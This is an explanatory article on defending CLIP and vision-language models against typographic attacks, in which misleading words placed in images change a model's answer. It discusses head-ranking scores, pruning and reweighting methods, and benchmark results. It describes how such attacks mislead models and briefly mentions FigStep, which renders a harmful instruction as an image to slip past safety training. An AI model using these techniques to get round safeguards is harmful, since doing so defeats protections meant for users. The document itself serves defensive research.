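# Can pruning attention heads stop vision-language models from relying too much on text?

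## What are textual cues, attention heads and pruning?

Vision-language models are neural networks that relate images to text. Some pick the label that best fits an image, and others answer questions about it in sentences. Most can also read words in an image, which leads to a characteristic error. If the word "Goose" is laid over a photograph of a cat, the model may label the cat a goose (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*). Placing words in an image to mislead a model is called a typographic attack.

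One proposed remedy is to switch off the few attention heads that pass on information about text in the image. Attention heads are components that move information from one part of the image to another, and they can be switched off without retraining the model. Whether this can work depends on how the model gets from an image to an answer, and at what point the text affects that process.

### How CLIP labels an image, and why it can read

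The model that mistakes the cat is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which OpenAI announced in early 2021. CLIP consists of two networks. A vision encoder turns an image into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. To classify an image, the user writes down some candidate labels and compares the image's vector u with each label's vector v by cosine similarity:

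cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity between the image's vector and a label's vector is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The model picks the label with the highest similarity. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clock next to the word "taxi". When the only candidate labels are "clock" and "taxi", the model gives "taxi" a probability of 87.6%. The forced choice is part of the problem, because neither label describes a clock beside a note that says "taxi". But a vector that represented only the object would still be closer to "clock", so the encoder must have included the word's meaning too.

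CLIP learns to read text in images because of how it is trained. It learns from web images and their captions, and each training step pulls an image's vector towards its own caption and pushes it away from the captions of other images. This objective does not distinguish between objects shown in an image and words written in it. If a photograph shows the word "bakery" over a door and the caption mentions a bakery, reading the sign is an easy way to find the match. Liu and colleagues attribute CLIP's ability to recognise objects and its ability to read to this same objective.

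Training data also matter. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten models with the same architecture but different training datasets, and accuracy on attacked photographs ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. The datasets differ in size as well as content, so the comparison does not isolate a cause. For one dataset, DataComp, the model trained on the larger version was more vulnerable (68.4% accuracy against 80.1%), which would fit the idea that more training makes models better at reading and therefore more vulnerable.

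Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) first described the problem in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. According to the paper's contributions note, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that the model was learning to read and proposed research into attacks that exploit this. The team examined single neurons in a version of CLIP built on a ResNet, an older design without the transformer's layers of attention heads. OpenAI's own account of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, describes one neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, and by activating it the researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* shows that handwriting also worked, with an example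 in which CLIP labelled an apple an iPod when it had a handwritten note saying "iPod" on it.

Neurons like these are a problem for pruning, because removing one that responds alike to a spider and to the written word "spider" would presumably make the model worse at recognising spiders. Pruning can work only if some part of the network processes written words separately, and later researchers have looked for such a part among the attention heads.

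### From patches to an answer

Most CLIP models now use a vision transformer as their image encoder. It cuts the image into small squares and turns each into a vector called a patch token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 196 patch tokens. The encoder also adds a class token, which doesn't represent any particular part of the image but gathers a summary of the whole image over successive layers. CLIP classifies the image from the class token, so a word written in the image can change the label only if information about the word reaches that token.

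Attention heads do the moving. In each head, every token i has a query vector q and every token j a key vector k, and their product gives a score:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

where d is the length of these vectors. A softmax function turns the scores for token i into weights Aᵢⱼ, which are positive and add up to 1. Each token also has a value vector vⱼ, the content it can pass on, and the head's output at token i is the weighted sum

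oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, an earlier paper from the same group (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), describes queries and keys as determining where information comes from, and values as determining what that information is. Suppose that, for the class token, a head puts a weight of 0.8 on the patches containing the word "Goose" and 0.2 on those showing the cat's fur. The class token then receives mostly information about the word, provided that the values of those patches encode it.

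Each layer has several heads that run in parallel. An output matrix maps their results back to full width, and the layer adds them to the residual stream, the running vector that each token carries from layer to layer. The layer's feed-forward network also adds its output to the stream. Because these contributions are added together, a researcher can remove one head's contribution and leave the rest of the sum unchanged. But later layers then compute from an altered stream, so removing a head also has indirect effects, and only tests on real images can show how large they are.

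A large vision-language model (LVLM) combines a vision encoder with a language model. In the usual design, a small connecting network converts the encoder's patch tokens into vectors like those the language model uses for words. The language model processes these together with the prompt and writes its answer. Many LVLMs have no dedicated class token, as Liu and colleagues point out in the concept-localization paper, and rely on all the patch tokens instead. The word "goose" can therefore influence the answer through many tokens, whereas in CLIP its influence had to pass through a single summary. This is one reason to doubt that a fix for CLIP would also work for LVLMs.

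### Three kinds of textual cue

The complaint that these models rely too much on text groups together errors with different causes. Some errors come from words inside the image, like the word on the cat. These words occupy particular patches and pass through the vision encoder, and anyone can cover them up to see whether the answer changes. They are a local text artifact, which is a misleading feature confined to one spot in the picture.

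A textual cue can also be a claim in the prompt. Suppose someone uploads an ordinary photograph of a cat and asks why the goose is sitting on the sofa. This disagreement between prompt and image is called a modality conflict, and a model that explains the goose's behaviour has followed the prompt. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), a benchmark of deliberately constructed conflicts between image and text, cautions against concluding that a model should always trust the image. Pictures can be ambiguous or deceptive, so a system may do better to point out the disagreement or ask for clarification.

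A vision-language model can also rely on associations its language model learned between things that usually go together. For example, a model asked to count the legs in a drawing of a five-legged cat may answer four, because cats in its training text have four. The association is stored in the model's weights, and neither the image nor the prompt contains any misleading text.

In the usual LVLM, a head in the vision encoder can contribute only to errors caused by words inside the image. The claim about the goose bypasses the encoder and goes straight to the language model, and the habit about legs is already in the language model. It is therefore not obvious how silencing text-reading heads, the encoder heads that mainly carry information about rendered text, could help with either, though silencing heads inside the language model might. Silencing text-reading heads may also remove useful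 text, since a head that carries "Goose" may also carry the "Stop" on a road sign.

### How often words in an image still mislead models

Westerhoff and colleagues took 1,162 photographs of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, and made a second copy of each with the writing covered. The words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-type models. Among LVLMs, the size of the drop varied widely. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, an open model, fell from 97.5% to 58.4%, while the 34-billion version, which has the same vision encoder, fell only from 99.0% to 84.9%, so the language model also affects the size of the drop. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8.2 points and OpenAI's GPT-4o lost 2.7.

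A sticky note with an unrelated word is a weak attack, so those last figures are not good evidence that the problem is going away. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested four LVLMs on the same notes and on two harder sets. The first, SceneTAP, plans the text and its position so that it looks like part of the scene. The second consists of self-generated attacks, in which an LVLM writes misleading text to suit the context. The table gives attacked accuracy, the share of correct answers with the misleading text present.

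| Model | Handwritten notes | SceneTAP | Self-generated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |

We can't work out how many errors the words caused from attacked accuracy alone, since a model also gets some clean images wrong. Lu and colleagues compared accuracy with and without the added text in a smaller experiment with 600 images, 200 from each source. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision averaged 88.9% without the text and 57.1% with it. Blurring, rotating or otherwise restyling the words raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while changing or removing their meaning raised it to 86.6%. The words' meaning therefore misled the models much more than the visual clutter did.

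Misleading text in images also affects newer open models. In the concept-localization paper, Liu and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families, without any defence, on multiple-choice questions about photographs with a wrong object name printed into them. The models answered between 44% and 70% of the questions correctly. The questions come from RIO-Bench, which Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues built in *Read or Ignore?* (2025) to test whether a model can read text when the question calls for it and ignore it otherwise. In that paper's tests, the older LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 93.5% on clean images to 73.7% on attacked ones, and words closer in meaning to the true object reduced accuracy more.

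None of these tests includes a model released in 2026, so the rate for the strongest current systems is unknown. It would be hard to give as a single number anyway, because it depends on the type of attack. Sticky notes hardly ever mislead GPT-4.1-mini, but it gets almost half of the self-generated attacks wrong.

### What it means to prune a head

Pruning a head here usually means leaving it in place and overwriting its output while the model runs, which is easy to undo. Elsewhere in machine learning, pruning often means deleting weights to make a network smaller. The simplest method, zero ablation, replaces the head's output with zeros. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025), the best-known defence of this kind for CLIP, zeroes only what the selected heads write to the class token and leaves the patch tokens alone. For LVLMs without a class token, Liu and colleagues zero the selected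 heads' output for all patch tokens, which is a heavier intervention.

Attention reweighting keeps the head but changes how its attention is distributed. The researcher sets the class token's weight on itself to a chosen number a, between 0 and 1, and scales the patch weights so that they add up to 1 − a. For example, if a head puts weight 0.2 on the class token, 0.6 on the patches under "Goose" and 0.2 on the cat, setting a = 0.6 lowers the word's weight to 0.3 and the cat's to 0.1. The word still has three times the cat's weight, but the image's total weight falls from 0.8 to 0.4. At a = 1, the setting in the concept-localization paper, all patch weights are zero and the head contributes only the class token's own value vector. This removes the cat along with the word, so it is harmless only to the extent that the chosen heads carried little information about cats. The method also needs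 a class token, which rules out many LVLMs.

Both interventions act on every image, including those with no text in them. Gating is an attempt to avoid this. In the label-free suppression paper, Liu and colleagues measure how strongly a head is firing by φ, the length of the vector it adds to the class token. They record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of φ on images without text, and afterwards suppress the head only when

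(φ − μ) / σ > θ

for a chosen threshold θ. With θ = 2, for instance, the head falls silent only on images where its output is more than two standard deviations above normal. What the rule detects is unusual activity, and a genuine street sign might well set it off too.

Visual-token pruning is a different technique with a confusingly similar name. It discards some of the patch tokens to speed up the language model, which then has fewer vectors to process. It leaves every attention head in place, and whether the misleading word survives depends on which patches it discards.

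The phrase "safety-relevant head" also has two meanings. It can refer to a text-reading head, through which an attack enters, or to a refusal-related head, which helps the language model recognise or refuse harmful requests. Many papers call the second kind "safety heads". A single attack can involve both. FigStep, which Lu and colleagues mention among earlier attacks, prints a harmful instruction as an image to get round safety training that works on typed prompts. Silencing a text-reading head might keep the instruction from getting through, whereas silencing a refusal-related head would make the model more likely to comply. The case for pruning concerns only text-reading heads, so a finding that a model became less safe after losing its "safety heads" is not by itself evidence against that case.

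## Which heads read text in images, and how are they found?

CLIP encoders range from 144 attention heads in ViT-B, the smallest version that most of the papers test, to 576 in ViT-bigG, the largest. To silence only the heads that read text, researchers first have to rank all the heads by how much information about text they carry. Hufe and colleagues rank them by where they attend, while Liu and colleagues rank them by what they output.

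### Where text reaches the class token

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, the first version of the *Dyslexify* paper, started with whole layers. They took ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, and printed the name of a randomly chosen wrong class on each photograph. Every image then had two labels, one for the object and one for the word. At each layer they trained two linear probes on the class token, one for each label. A linear probe is a very simple classifier, which computes

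ŷ = wᵀh + b

where h is the class token's vector at that layer, and the probe learns w and b from examples. If a probe can name the word, then information about the word has reached the class token by that layer.

In all five models, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG, the object probes became more accurate gradually across layers. The text probes did poorly throughout the first half of the network, improved abruptly in the second half, and ended above 99% accuracy.

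Attention blocks consistently raised the accuracy of the probes, while the feed-forward blocks, or MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), tended to lower it. Attention would be expected to bring the word in, since only attention heads move information between tokens, but the role of the MLPs is less clear. Hufe and colleagues also counted how many principal components (independent directions of variation) they needed to account for 95% of the variance in the class token. In ViT-B this number mostly rose after attention blocks and fell after MLPs, especially in layers 3 to 7, which suggests that MLPs compress or discard information. But the MLPs in layers 9 and 11 raised it, and the attention block in layer 11 lowered it sharply. An MLP could also lower probe accuracy by re-encoding the information in a form that a weighted sum can't pick out.

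A probe shows that information is present in CLIP, but CLIP might not use it. The 100 printed words also differ in their letters, so a probe can distinguish them without information about their meaning. The probes do narrow the search to the attention heads in the second half of the network.

### Ranking heads by where they attend

To rank individual heads, Hufe and colleagues defined the Typographic Attention Score, which is the share of a head's patch attention that falls on text. For one image it is

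T = Σ(text patches) Aₜ / Σ(all patches) Aₜ

where Aₜ is the weight that the head gives to patch t when it writes to the class token. The head's score is the average over many images. The weight on the class token itself doesn't count. Suppose a head puts 0.10 on the class token, 0.60 on the patches with text and 0.30 on the other patches. Its score is 0.60 / 0.90, or about 0.67. If the text fills two of the 14 rows of patches, a head that spread its attention evenly would score 2/14, or about 0.14.

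They computed the score on 10,000 photographs from the website Unsplash, with text added at the bottom centre of each. Attention spread evenly across these images would have scored about 0.21, and the heads of ViT-B averaged 0.27, so most did not focus especially on the text. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored up to three times the average. The text probes began to improve only after the layers with these heads, and the larger models showed a similar pattern.

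Because the text was always in the same place, a head that favoured the bottom of every picture would also score well. Hufe and colleagues have some evidence that the highest-scoring head in ViT-B, head 5 in layer 6, does not work this way. They measured its total attention to image patches on ImageNet-100 images where the text could be anywhere. The head attended to the patches more when there was text. When there was none, it tended to attend to the class token instead, which the paper interprets as a way of turning the head off. Some images without added text also produced strong patch attention, and these turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags. Patch attention separated images with added text from the originals with an ROC-AUC of 0.887, meaning that a random image with added text would rank above a random original 88.7% of the time. The watermarks probably lowered that figure,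 since they made some of the originals count as errors.

To decide how many heads to silence, Hufe and colleagues add heads to the set one at a time, from the highest score down, and check accuracy on labelled clean images after each addition. In the first version of the paper, they stop once accuracy has fallen by one percentage point. The size of the set therefore depends on how much clean accuracy they were willing to lose, and there may be no natural boundary between heads that read text and heads that don't. They selected 6 heads in ViT-B and 59 in ViT-bigG in that version, and 8 and 26 in the revised paper.

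They then changed the attention of the selected heads directly. CLIP became less likely to choose the printed label when they moved attention away from the patches, and more likely when they moved it towards them. This shows that the heads carry text to the class token as a group, but not that every head does so or that the score ranked them in the right order.

### Ranking heads by what they pass on

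A head might attend to the image patches covered by the word "Goose" but pass on only their colour or the presence of sharp edges, depending on its value vectors. In the label-free suppression paper, Liu and colleagues object to the Typographic Attention Score for this reason, arguing that attention is a noisy guide to what a head transmits.

Their alternative is to ask which patches increase a particular feature in the head's output. Let u be a direction in the head's output space that stands for some feature, such as the presence of lettering. The amount of the feature in patch j is Vⱼ = vⱼ · u, and the amount that the head delivers to the class token is F = Σⱼ Aⱼ Vⱼ. Now raise patch j's attention score sⱼ slightly. The softmax increases that patch's weight at the rate Aⱼ(1 − Aⱼ) and reduces the weight of every other token k at the rate AⱼAₖ. Adding up the effects on F gives

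∂F/∂sⱼ = Aⱼ (Vⱼ − F)

This gradient is positive when the patch carries more of the feature than the head's weighted average, and it is large only if the head also attends to that patch.

For the head in the earlier example, we can treat each group of patches as a single token. If the text has V = 2, the rest of the picture 0.5 and the class token 0, then F = 1.35. The attribution is 0.60 × (2 − 1.35) = 0.39 for the text and −0.26 for the rest of the picture. If we swap the values of the text and the rest of the picture, F falls to 0.9, and the attribution becomes −0.24 for the text and 0.33 for the rest. The Typographic Attention Score is 0.67 in both cases because the attention weights haven't changed, although in the second case the feature comes mainly from the rest of the picture.

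To turn this into a score, Liu and colleagues keep only the positive attributions and average them over the text patches (a⁺) and over the other patches (a⁻). The normalized Text Attribution Score is

a⁺ / (a⁺ + a⁻)

It runs from 0 to 1, and a head's score is the mean over many directions u and many images. Its name is easy to confuse with the Typographic Attention Score, but it measures the source of what a head transmits, not just where the head attends.

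The calculation requires images in which the position of the text is known. Liu and colleagues make these from photographs, which need no labels, by squeezing each one to 80% of its height or width and printing a word in the strip this leaves along one side. They choose the side at random so that a head can't score well by always attending to the bottom of the picture.

Attention and attribution maps differed in two ViT-B/16 examples, an image of a boar beside a neon sign reading "cauliflower" and one of a melon with a note reading "pot". In two of the selected heads, the attention maps strayed from the text while the attribution maps stayed on it. The heads' coverage of the text also varied between images. One head in layer 10 picked up "cauliflower" but missed "pot", and one in layer 11 covered "pot" fully but "cauliflower" only in part. The heads therefore seem to divide text processing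 among themselves, and a handful of images would not be enough to find them all.

### Choosing the directions at random

The attribution formula needs a direction u, but nobody knows in advance which direction in a head represents lettering. In the concept-localization paper, Liu and colleagues draw directions at random and argue that, with enough draws, some should come close to the right one.

Write a patch's value vector as v = αc + ξ, where c is the true direction for text, α is its strength in that patch and ξ is everything else the patch carries. Measured along a random direction u, this becomes

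v · u = α(c · u) + ξ · u

The first term is the signal and the second is interference. A draw succeeds if the signal in the weakest text patch exceeds the largest interference in any patch. With no safety margin, their estimate of the chance of success simplifies to

p ≈ exp(−2 (|ξ|/α)² ln N)

where N is the number of tokens, |ξ| is the largest interference in any patch and α is the signal in the weakest text patch. To have at least one success with probability P takes K ≥ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p) draws.

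The number of draws needed depends heavily on the strength of the signal. With 197 tokens and interference half as strong as the signal, p is about 7%, and 41 draws give a 95% chance of success. If the two are equally strong, p falls to about 1 in 39,000, and the same chance takes more than 116,000 draws. Liu and colleagues use 16 draws per dimension, or 1,024 for a head with 64 dimensions, so their argument covers heads in which text clearly dominates. The need for a strong signal also explains why they work inside single heads, since the full residual stream includes the output of all the other heads, which would make the interference much larger.

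However, the argument is about finding at least one good direction, while the method scores a head by the mean over all directions, most of which are presumably poor. Liu and colleagues show that a poorly aligned direction gives a diffuse attribution map, so such directions may just dilute the score. The derivation gives a reason to try the method, but experiments are needed to show whether it works.

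The method needs little data or compute. It uses 1,280 images and takes 7.5 seconds for ViT-B/16 and 45.7 seconds for ViT-bigG/14 on a single A100 graphics processor. By default, it selects every head that scores more than one standard deviation above the average for its layer, which gives 15 heads on ViT-H/14. A threshold of half a standard deviation gives 24 heads and about the same accuracy under attack, while a threshold of two standard deviations gives only four heads and a clearly weaker defence.

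Liu and colleagues look for heads to suppress only in the last fifth of the layers. This excludes layer 6 of ViT-B, where Hufe and colleagues found their highest-scoring head, so the two groups can't have selected the same set of heads. Liu and colleagues also plotted the score over the last half of the layers in two models. Text-reading heads were spread fairly evenly in ViT-B/16, whereas ViT-H/14 had what they call a "dark zone" from layer 22 to 26. They don't explain the difference.

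### Learning the directions instead

The label-free suppression paper replaces the random directions with learned ones. Liu and colleagues train a sparse dictionary, a long list of directions called latents. For each input, they use only the 128 most active latents in an attention block, and they train these to reproduce what the whole block adds to the residual stream, so each latent tends to represent one recurring feature. Each latent also draws on a single head, so a latent for text identifies a particular head.

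The text attribution score works with these latents too. But a dictionary also allows a different test that needs no added text at all. For each latent c, take the N images that activate it most and compare their CLIP vectors e₁, …, e_N. The Clarity Score is their average pairwise cosine similarity:

CS(c) = (1 / N(N − 1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

Liu and colleagues score each head by averaging the Clarity Scores of its latents, then select heads that score more than one standard deviation below the average for their layer. A latent's Clarity Score is high when the images that activate it are similar according to CLIP, as with a latent that responds to Siamese cats. The score is low for a latent that responds to the words "Tamron" and "Tabor", because its images have only the lettering in common.

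Dreyer and colleagues devised the Clarity Score to check whether a latent stands for one coherent concept, so a low score alone doesn't indicate text. A latent that responded to picture borders, or to nothing in particular, would also have an incoherent set of images. But in all 29 blocks in the last fifth of the layers of five CLIP models, heads with lower clarity tended to have higher text attribution. This agreement matters because the two scores use quite different measurements. The early layers had no consistent relationship. Each block has few heads, so the individual correlations aren't statistically significant, and blocks from the same model aren't independent of each other.

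Liu and colleagues point out that Basile and colleagues also reported letter-reading heads in late layers, after studying the geometry of what heads represent.

### Do the rankings predict what a head does?

Two scores could agree because both are wrong in the same way. A better test is to suppress one head at a time, measure how much accuracy on attacked images recovers, and check whether a score ranks the heads in the same order. Liu and colleagues did this for the late layers of two models. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 for the same order and 0 for no relationship. A shared dictionary is trained on all the heads of a block together.

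| How the heads are ranked | Needs added text? | ViT-B/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity Score, separate dictionary for each head | No | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Clarity Score, shared dictionary | No | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Text attribution score, separate dictionary for each head | Yes | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Text attribution score, shared dictionary | Yes | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Gradient ratio without a dictionary | Yes | 0.65 | 0.40 |

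The method in the last row is simpler than the others. It ranks heads directly by the ratio of their gradient attributions, and it does slightly better than the text attribution score on both models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ranking heads for defence works as well without their separate dictionaries. The dictionaries also show which features a head carries, and they provide a ranking that needs no added text. The Clarity Score's correlations fall a long way when the heads share one dictionary instead of each having its own.

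The comparison leaves out the Typographic Attention Score and the version of the text attribution score that uses random directions, so it doesn't test whether attention is a worse guide than attribution. There are good reasons to think it is, but the evidence comes from how well a classifier does after researchers silence the heads each method selects. That result also depends on how many heads they choose and which layers they search.

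The correlation on ViT-H/14 is only 0.40. Of the quarter of heads that mattered most in that model, 46% were also in the top quarter by Clarity Score, compared with 83% on ViT-B/16. Going from 1,000 images to 50,000 raised the correlation only from 0.37 to 0.40 on ViT-H/14, compared with 0.55 to 0.71 on ViT-B/16.

The rankings are nevertheless very stable. Rankings from different samples of 1,000 images correlated at 0.90 or more, and retraining the dictionaries for ViT-B/16 from new random starting points gave correlations of at least 0.989. Liu and colleagues found in the concept-localization paper that scores for random directions settle at around eight draws per dimension. Selection was much less stable in the encoder of InternVL3.5. A stable ranking is not necessarily accurate, and on ViT-H/14 the method consistently gives one that is only moderately accurate.

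Suppressing one head at a time is also an imperfect test of a head's importance. If two heads carry the same word, removing only one may change little, so both may look unimportant. A score that ranks single heads better can select a less effective group. On ViT-H/14, the Clarity Score ranks single heads better than text attribution with a shared dictionary, but silencing its chosen heads together restored 14.9 points of accuracy, compared with 17.6 for those chosen by text attribution.

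### When the images repeat the same words

The Clarity Score can make a head that reads text look like one that recognises objects, because it uses CLIP to judge how similar images are. CLIP vectors reflect the words in an image, so two unrelated photographs with the same word on them have similar vectors. If the scoring images repeat a few words, a latent that responds to text will therefore seem to have a coherent set of images.

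Liu and colleagues tested this with 2,500 images. Without added text, the Clarity Score's correlation with the effect of suppressing each head was 0.61 on ViT-B/16 and 0.28 on ViT-H/14. With words from a set of five printed on the images, it fell to 0.17 and 0.00. With a set of 100 words, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.19, still lower than without text. In the last layer of ViT-B/16, 69% of the latents that respond to text had a single word on at least half of their ten most activating images.

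They then measured the similarity of the same images with DINOv2 instead, a vision model trained without captions. The correlations on the five-word set recovered to 0.59 and 0.28. So the dictionaries had still grouped the images informatively, and the problem was using CLIP to compare them. An attacker can't easily exploit this because the model's owner chooses the scoring images. But it could happen by accident, for example with product photographs that all carry the same brand name or watermark.

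### Script or meaning?

The "text-reading heads" picked out by the text attribution score evidently respond to script, whether or not it spells anything. Liu and colleagues replaced the printed words with unreadable, scrambled letter shapes and left everything else the same. The score ranked the heads in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on ViT-B/16 and 0.79 on ViT-H/14. Scores from the scrambled shapes also predicted the effect of suppressing each head slightly better than scores from real words did (0.62 against 0.57 on ViT-B/16, and 0.39 against 0.35 on ViT-H/14).

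The heads may still carry information about particular words. Probes could name the word almost perfectly from the class token, which must get it from somewhere, and many of the latents in these heads respond mainly to one word. The heads may distinguish words by shape, with meaning processed at later stages. One latent groups "Tamron" with "Tabor", which look alike but have no obvious connection in meaning. That single example would be weak evidence on its own, but the rankings also suggest that the heads respond to form.

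Liu and colleagues also tried strips with no script in them. On ViT-H/14, the resulting head rankings hardly predicted the effect of suppressing a head (correlations of at most 0.175). On ViT-B/16, a solid or blank strip still gave a correlation of about 0.55, almost as high as with real words, while a textured strip gave 0.37. The supposed text-reading heads in the smaller model therefore overlap with heads that attend to borders, possibly because the method always prints text along an edge. Because of this overlap, silencing these heads in ViT-B/16 might also remove some information unrelated to text.

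The text-reading heads discussed here are all in the vision encoder, unlike the "OCR heads" (for optical character recognition) that other researchers have found in the language-model part of large vision-language models. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that OCR heads are a separate class from the heads that copy words from the prompt. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) reports instead that the two groups overlap in Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL. What OCR heads attend to also depends on the prompt. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026), the top-scoring heads of a Qwen3-VL model attended to a cartoon's subtitle when the prompt asked for a transcription, and to the mouse in the picture when it asked about the animal. A head in CLIP's image encoder can't adjust like this, because the encoder processes the image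 without access to the candidate labels.

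## How much does silencing text-reading heads help an image classifier?

Silencing text-reading heads restores much of the accuracy that CLIP loses when images contain misleading text. Most published accuracy gains on these images are between 10 and 30 percentage points, but they vary with the model, the test images and the method of choosing heads. Some test sets are so small that a few images can shift the result by several points.

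### How Dyslexify chooses its heads

Dyslexify works down the list of heads ranked by the Typographic Attention Score. To the earlier check on clean accuracy, the version that Hufe and colleagues published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026 adds a check on whether each head makes any difference under attack. The search uses the ImageNet-100 training photographs, with and without printed text, and runs as follows:

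1. Take the highest-scoring head that the search hasn't tried yet.
2. Silence it together with the heads already selected, and measure accuracy on both sets of images.
3. If accuracy on the attacked images hasn't improved, skip this head. After ten skips in a row, stop.
4. If accuracy on the clean images is now at least one percentage point below that of the original model, stop without adding the head.
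5. Otherwise add the head to the selection, reset the count of skips to zero and go back to step 1.

If C is the current selection and h is the new head, the two quantities are

gain = attacked accuracy with C and h silenced − attacked accuracy with C silenced

loss = clean accuracy of the original model − clean accuracy with C and h silenced

The search measures the gain in attacked accuracy against the current selection but the loss in clean accuracy against the untouched model, so the one-point limit on the loss applies to all the selected heads together. Suppose silencing three heads has lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. A fourth head raises attacked accuracy from 60% to 61% and brings the total loss to 0.8 points, so the search adds it. A fifth would raise attacked accuracy to 63%, but the total loss would reach 1.1 points, so the search stops, even if the sixth head on the list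 would have raised attacked accuracy without lowering clean accuracy.

The search also never returns to a head it has skipped, so it could miss a pair of heads that carry the same word. The selected set works, but it may not be the best one or include every head that reads text.

Hufe and colleagues selected 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B and 29 of 288 in ViT-L. They selected 24 to 29 heads in each of the three larger models, so the number hardly grows with model size beyond ViT-L. By their count, ViT-L has the largest share of selected heads, at 10.1%, and ViT-bigG the smallest, at 4.5%. The shares for the larger models may be somewhat too high, because these totals imply 12 heads per layer in every model, while Liu and colleagues describe layers of 16 heads in the label-free suppression paper.

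Testing the heads one by one took about an hour for ViT-B and six and a half hours for ViT-L on a single H200 graphics processor. Hufe and colleagues report that they found nearly the same heads with a much smaller random sample of the training images. A model's owner has to run this search only once, and silencing the heads doesn't slow the model down.

### What silencing a head removes

Dyslexify zeroes only what the selected heads write to the class token, so information about a word can still move between patches, and an unselected head could write it to the class token in a later layer. But blocking the most direct paths may be enough to change the label.

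To show that the selected heads cause the errors, Hufe and colleagues also adjusted them gradually with attention reweighting. With the class token's weight on itself set to α, the patches share the rest:

new weight on patch t = (1 − α) × Aₜ / Σ(all patches) Aₜ

The head from the earlier example puts 0.10 of its attention on the class token, 0.60 on the text and 0.30 on the rest of the picture. In the direction that stands for lettering, the values were 2 for the text, 0.5 for the rest and 0 for the class token. Different settings of α then give these results:

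| α | Weight on class token | Weight on text | Weight on rest of picture | Lettering delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 (unchanged) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hufe and colleagues varied α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on the attacked ImageNet-100 images. Higher values weakened the attack and lower values strengthened it. (The paper's equation and main text agree on this direction, though one caption reverses it.) In one example, the model at first gave "banana" a probability of 96.8% and "firearm", the actual object, 3.2%. With the attack suppressed, "firearm" rose to 75.4%. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for these effects. It might make the printed label less probable, but it wouldn't explain why the label becomes more probable when the same heads attend more to the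 patches.

With α at 1, the head still adds the class token's own value vector, so this differs from zero ablation. In the example, that vector had a value of 0 for lettering, but its components in other directions remain.

The remainder could matter because the highest-scoring head in ViT-B tends to attend to the class token when an image has no text, so α = 1 puts the head in roughly the state it would have on such an image. Later layers received input from heads in that state throughout training, but never from a head that adds exactly zero. In the concept-localization paper, Liu and colleagues use reweighting for CLIP because they say it keeps the model's representations consistent. A possible drawback is that earlier heads may already have passed the word to the class token, whose value vector would then carry some of that information onwards.

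In the label-free suppression paper, Liu and colleagues also tried five values of α on heads chosen by their own scores. Accuracy under attack rose steadily with α across the five CLIP models, while clean accuracy hardly changed, so they use α = 1 throughout. Hufe and colleagues use zero ablation for their final models, so any difference between the two groups' results may come partly from the operation, not only from the choice of heads.

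### Gains with Dyslexify

Hufe and colleagues tested the finished models on ImageNet-100 images with printed text and on three collections of photographs with handwritten notes: RTA-100 (1,000 images), Disentangling (180) and PAINT (110). The table gives accuracy before and after silencing on the printed-text images, and the gain in percentage points on each of the other three sets.

| Model | ImageNet-100 with text | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
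|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% → 66.8% | +12.0 | +31.1 | +14.5 |
| ViT-L | 51.9% → 72.2% | +16.6 | +10.0 | +14.5 |
| ViT-H | 54.1% → 75.3% | +15.2 | +26.7 | +21.8 |
| ViT-G | 46.7% → 68.8% | +12.0 | +9.4 | +16.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% → 78.6% | +11.9 | +20.0 | +21.8 |

Silencing the text-reading heads raises accuracy on ImageNet-100 images with added text by 16.7 to 22.1 points, depending on the model. ViT-B classifies 74.4% of the same images correctly without the text. Adding the text lowers its accuracy by 27.4 points, and silencing the heads restores 19.9 of them, or 73%. The share restored is 72% or 73% for ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-bigG, and 60% for ViT-G. Some of the remaining loss may occur because the text covers part of the object, which no change to the attention heads can fix.

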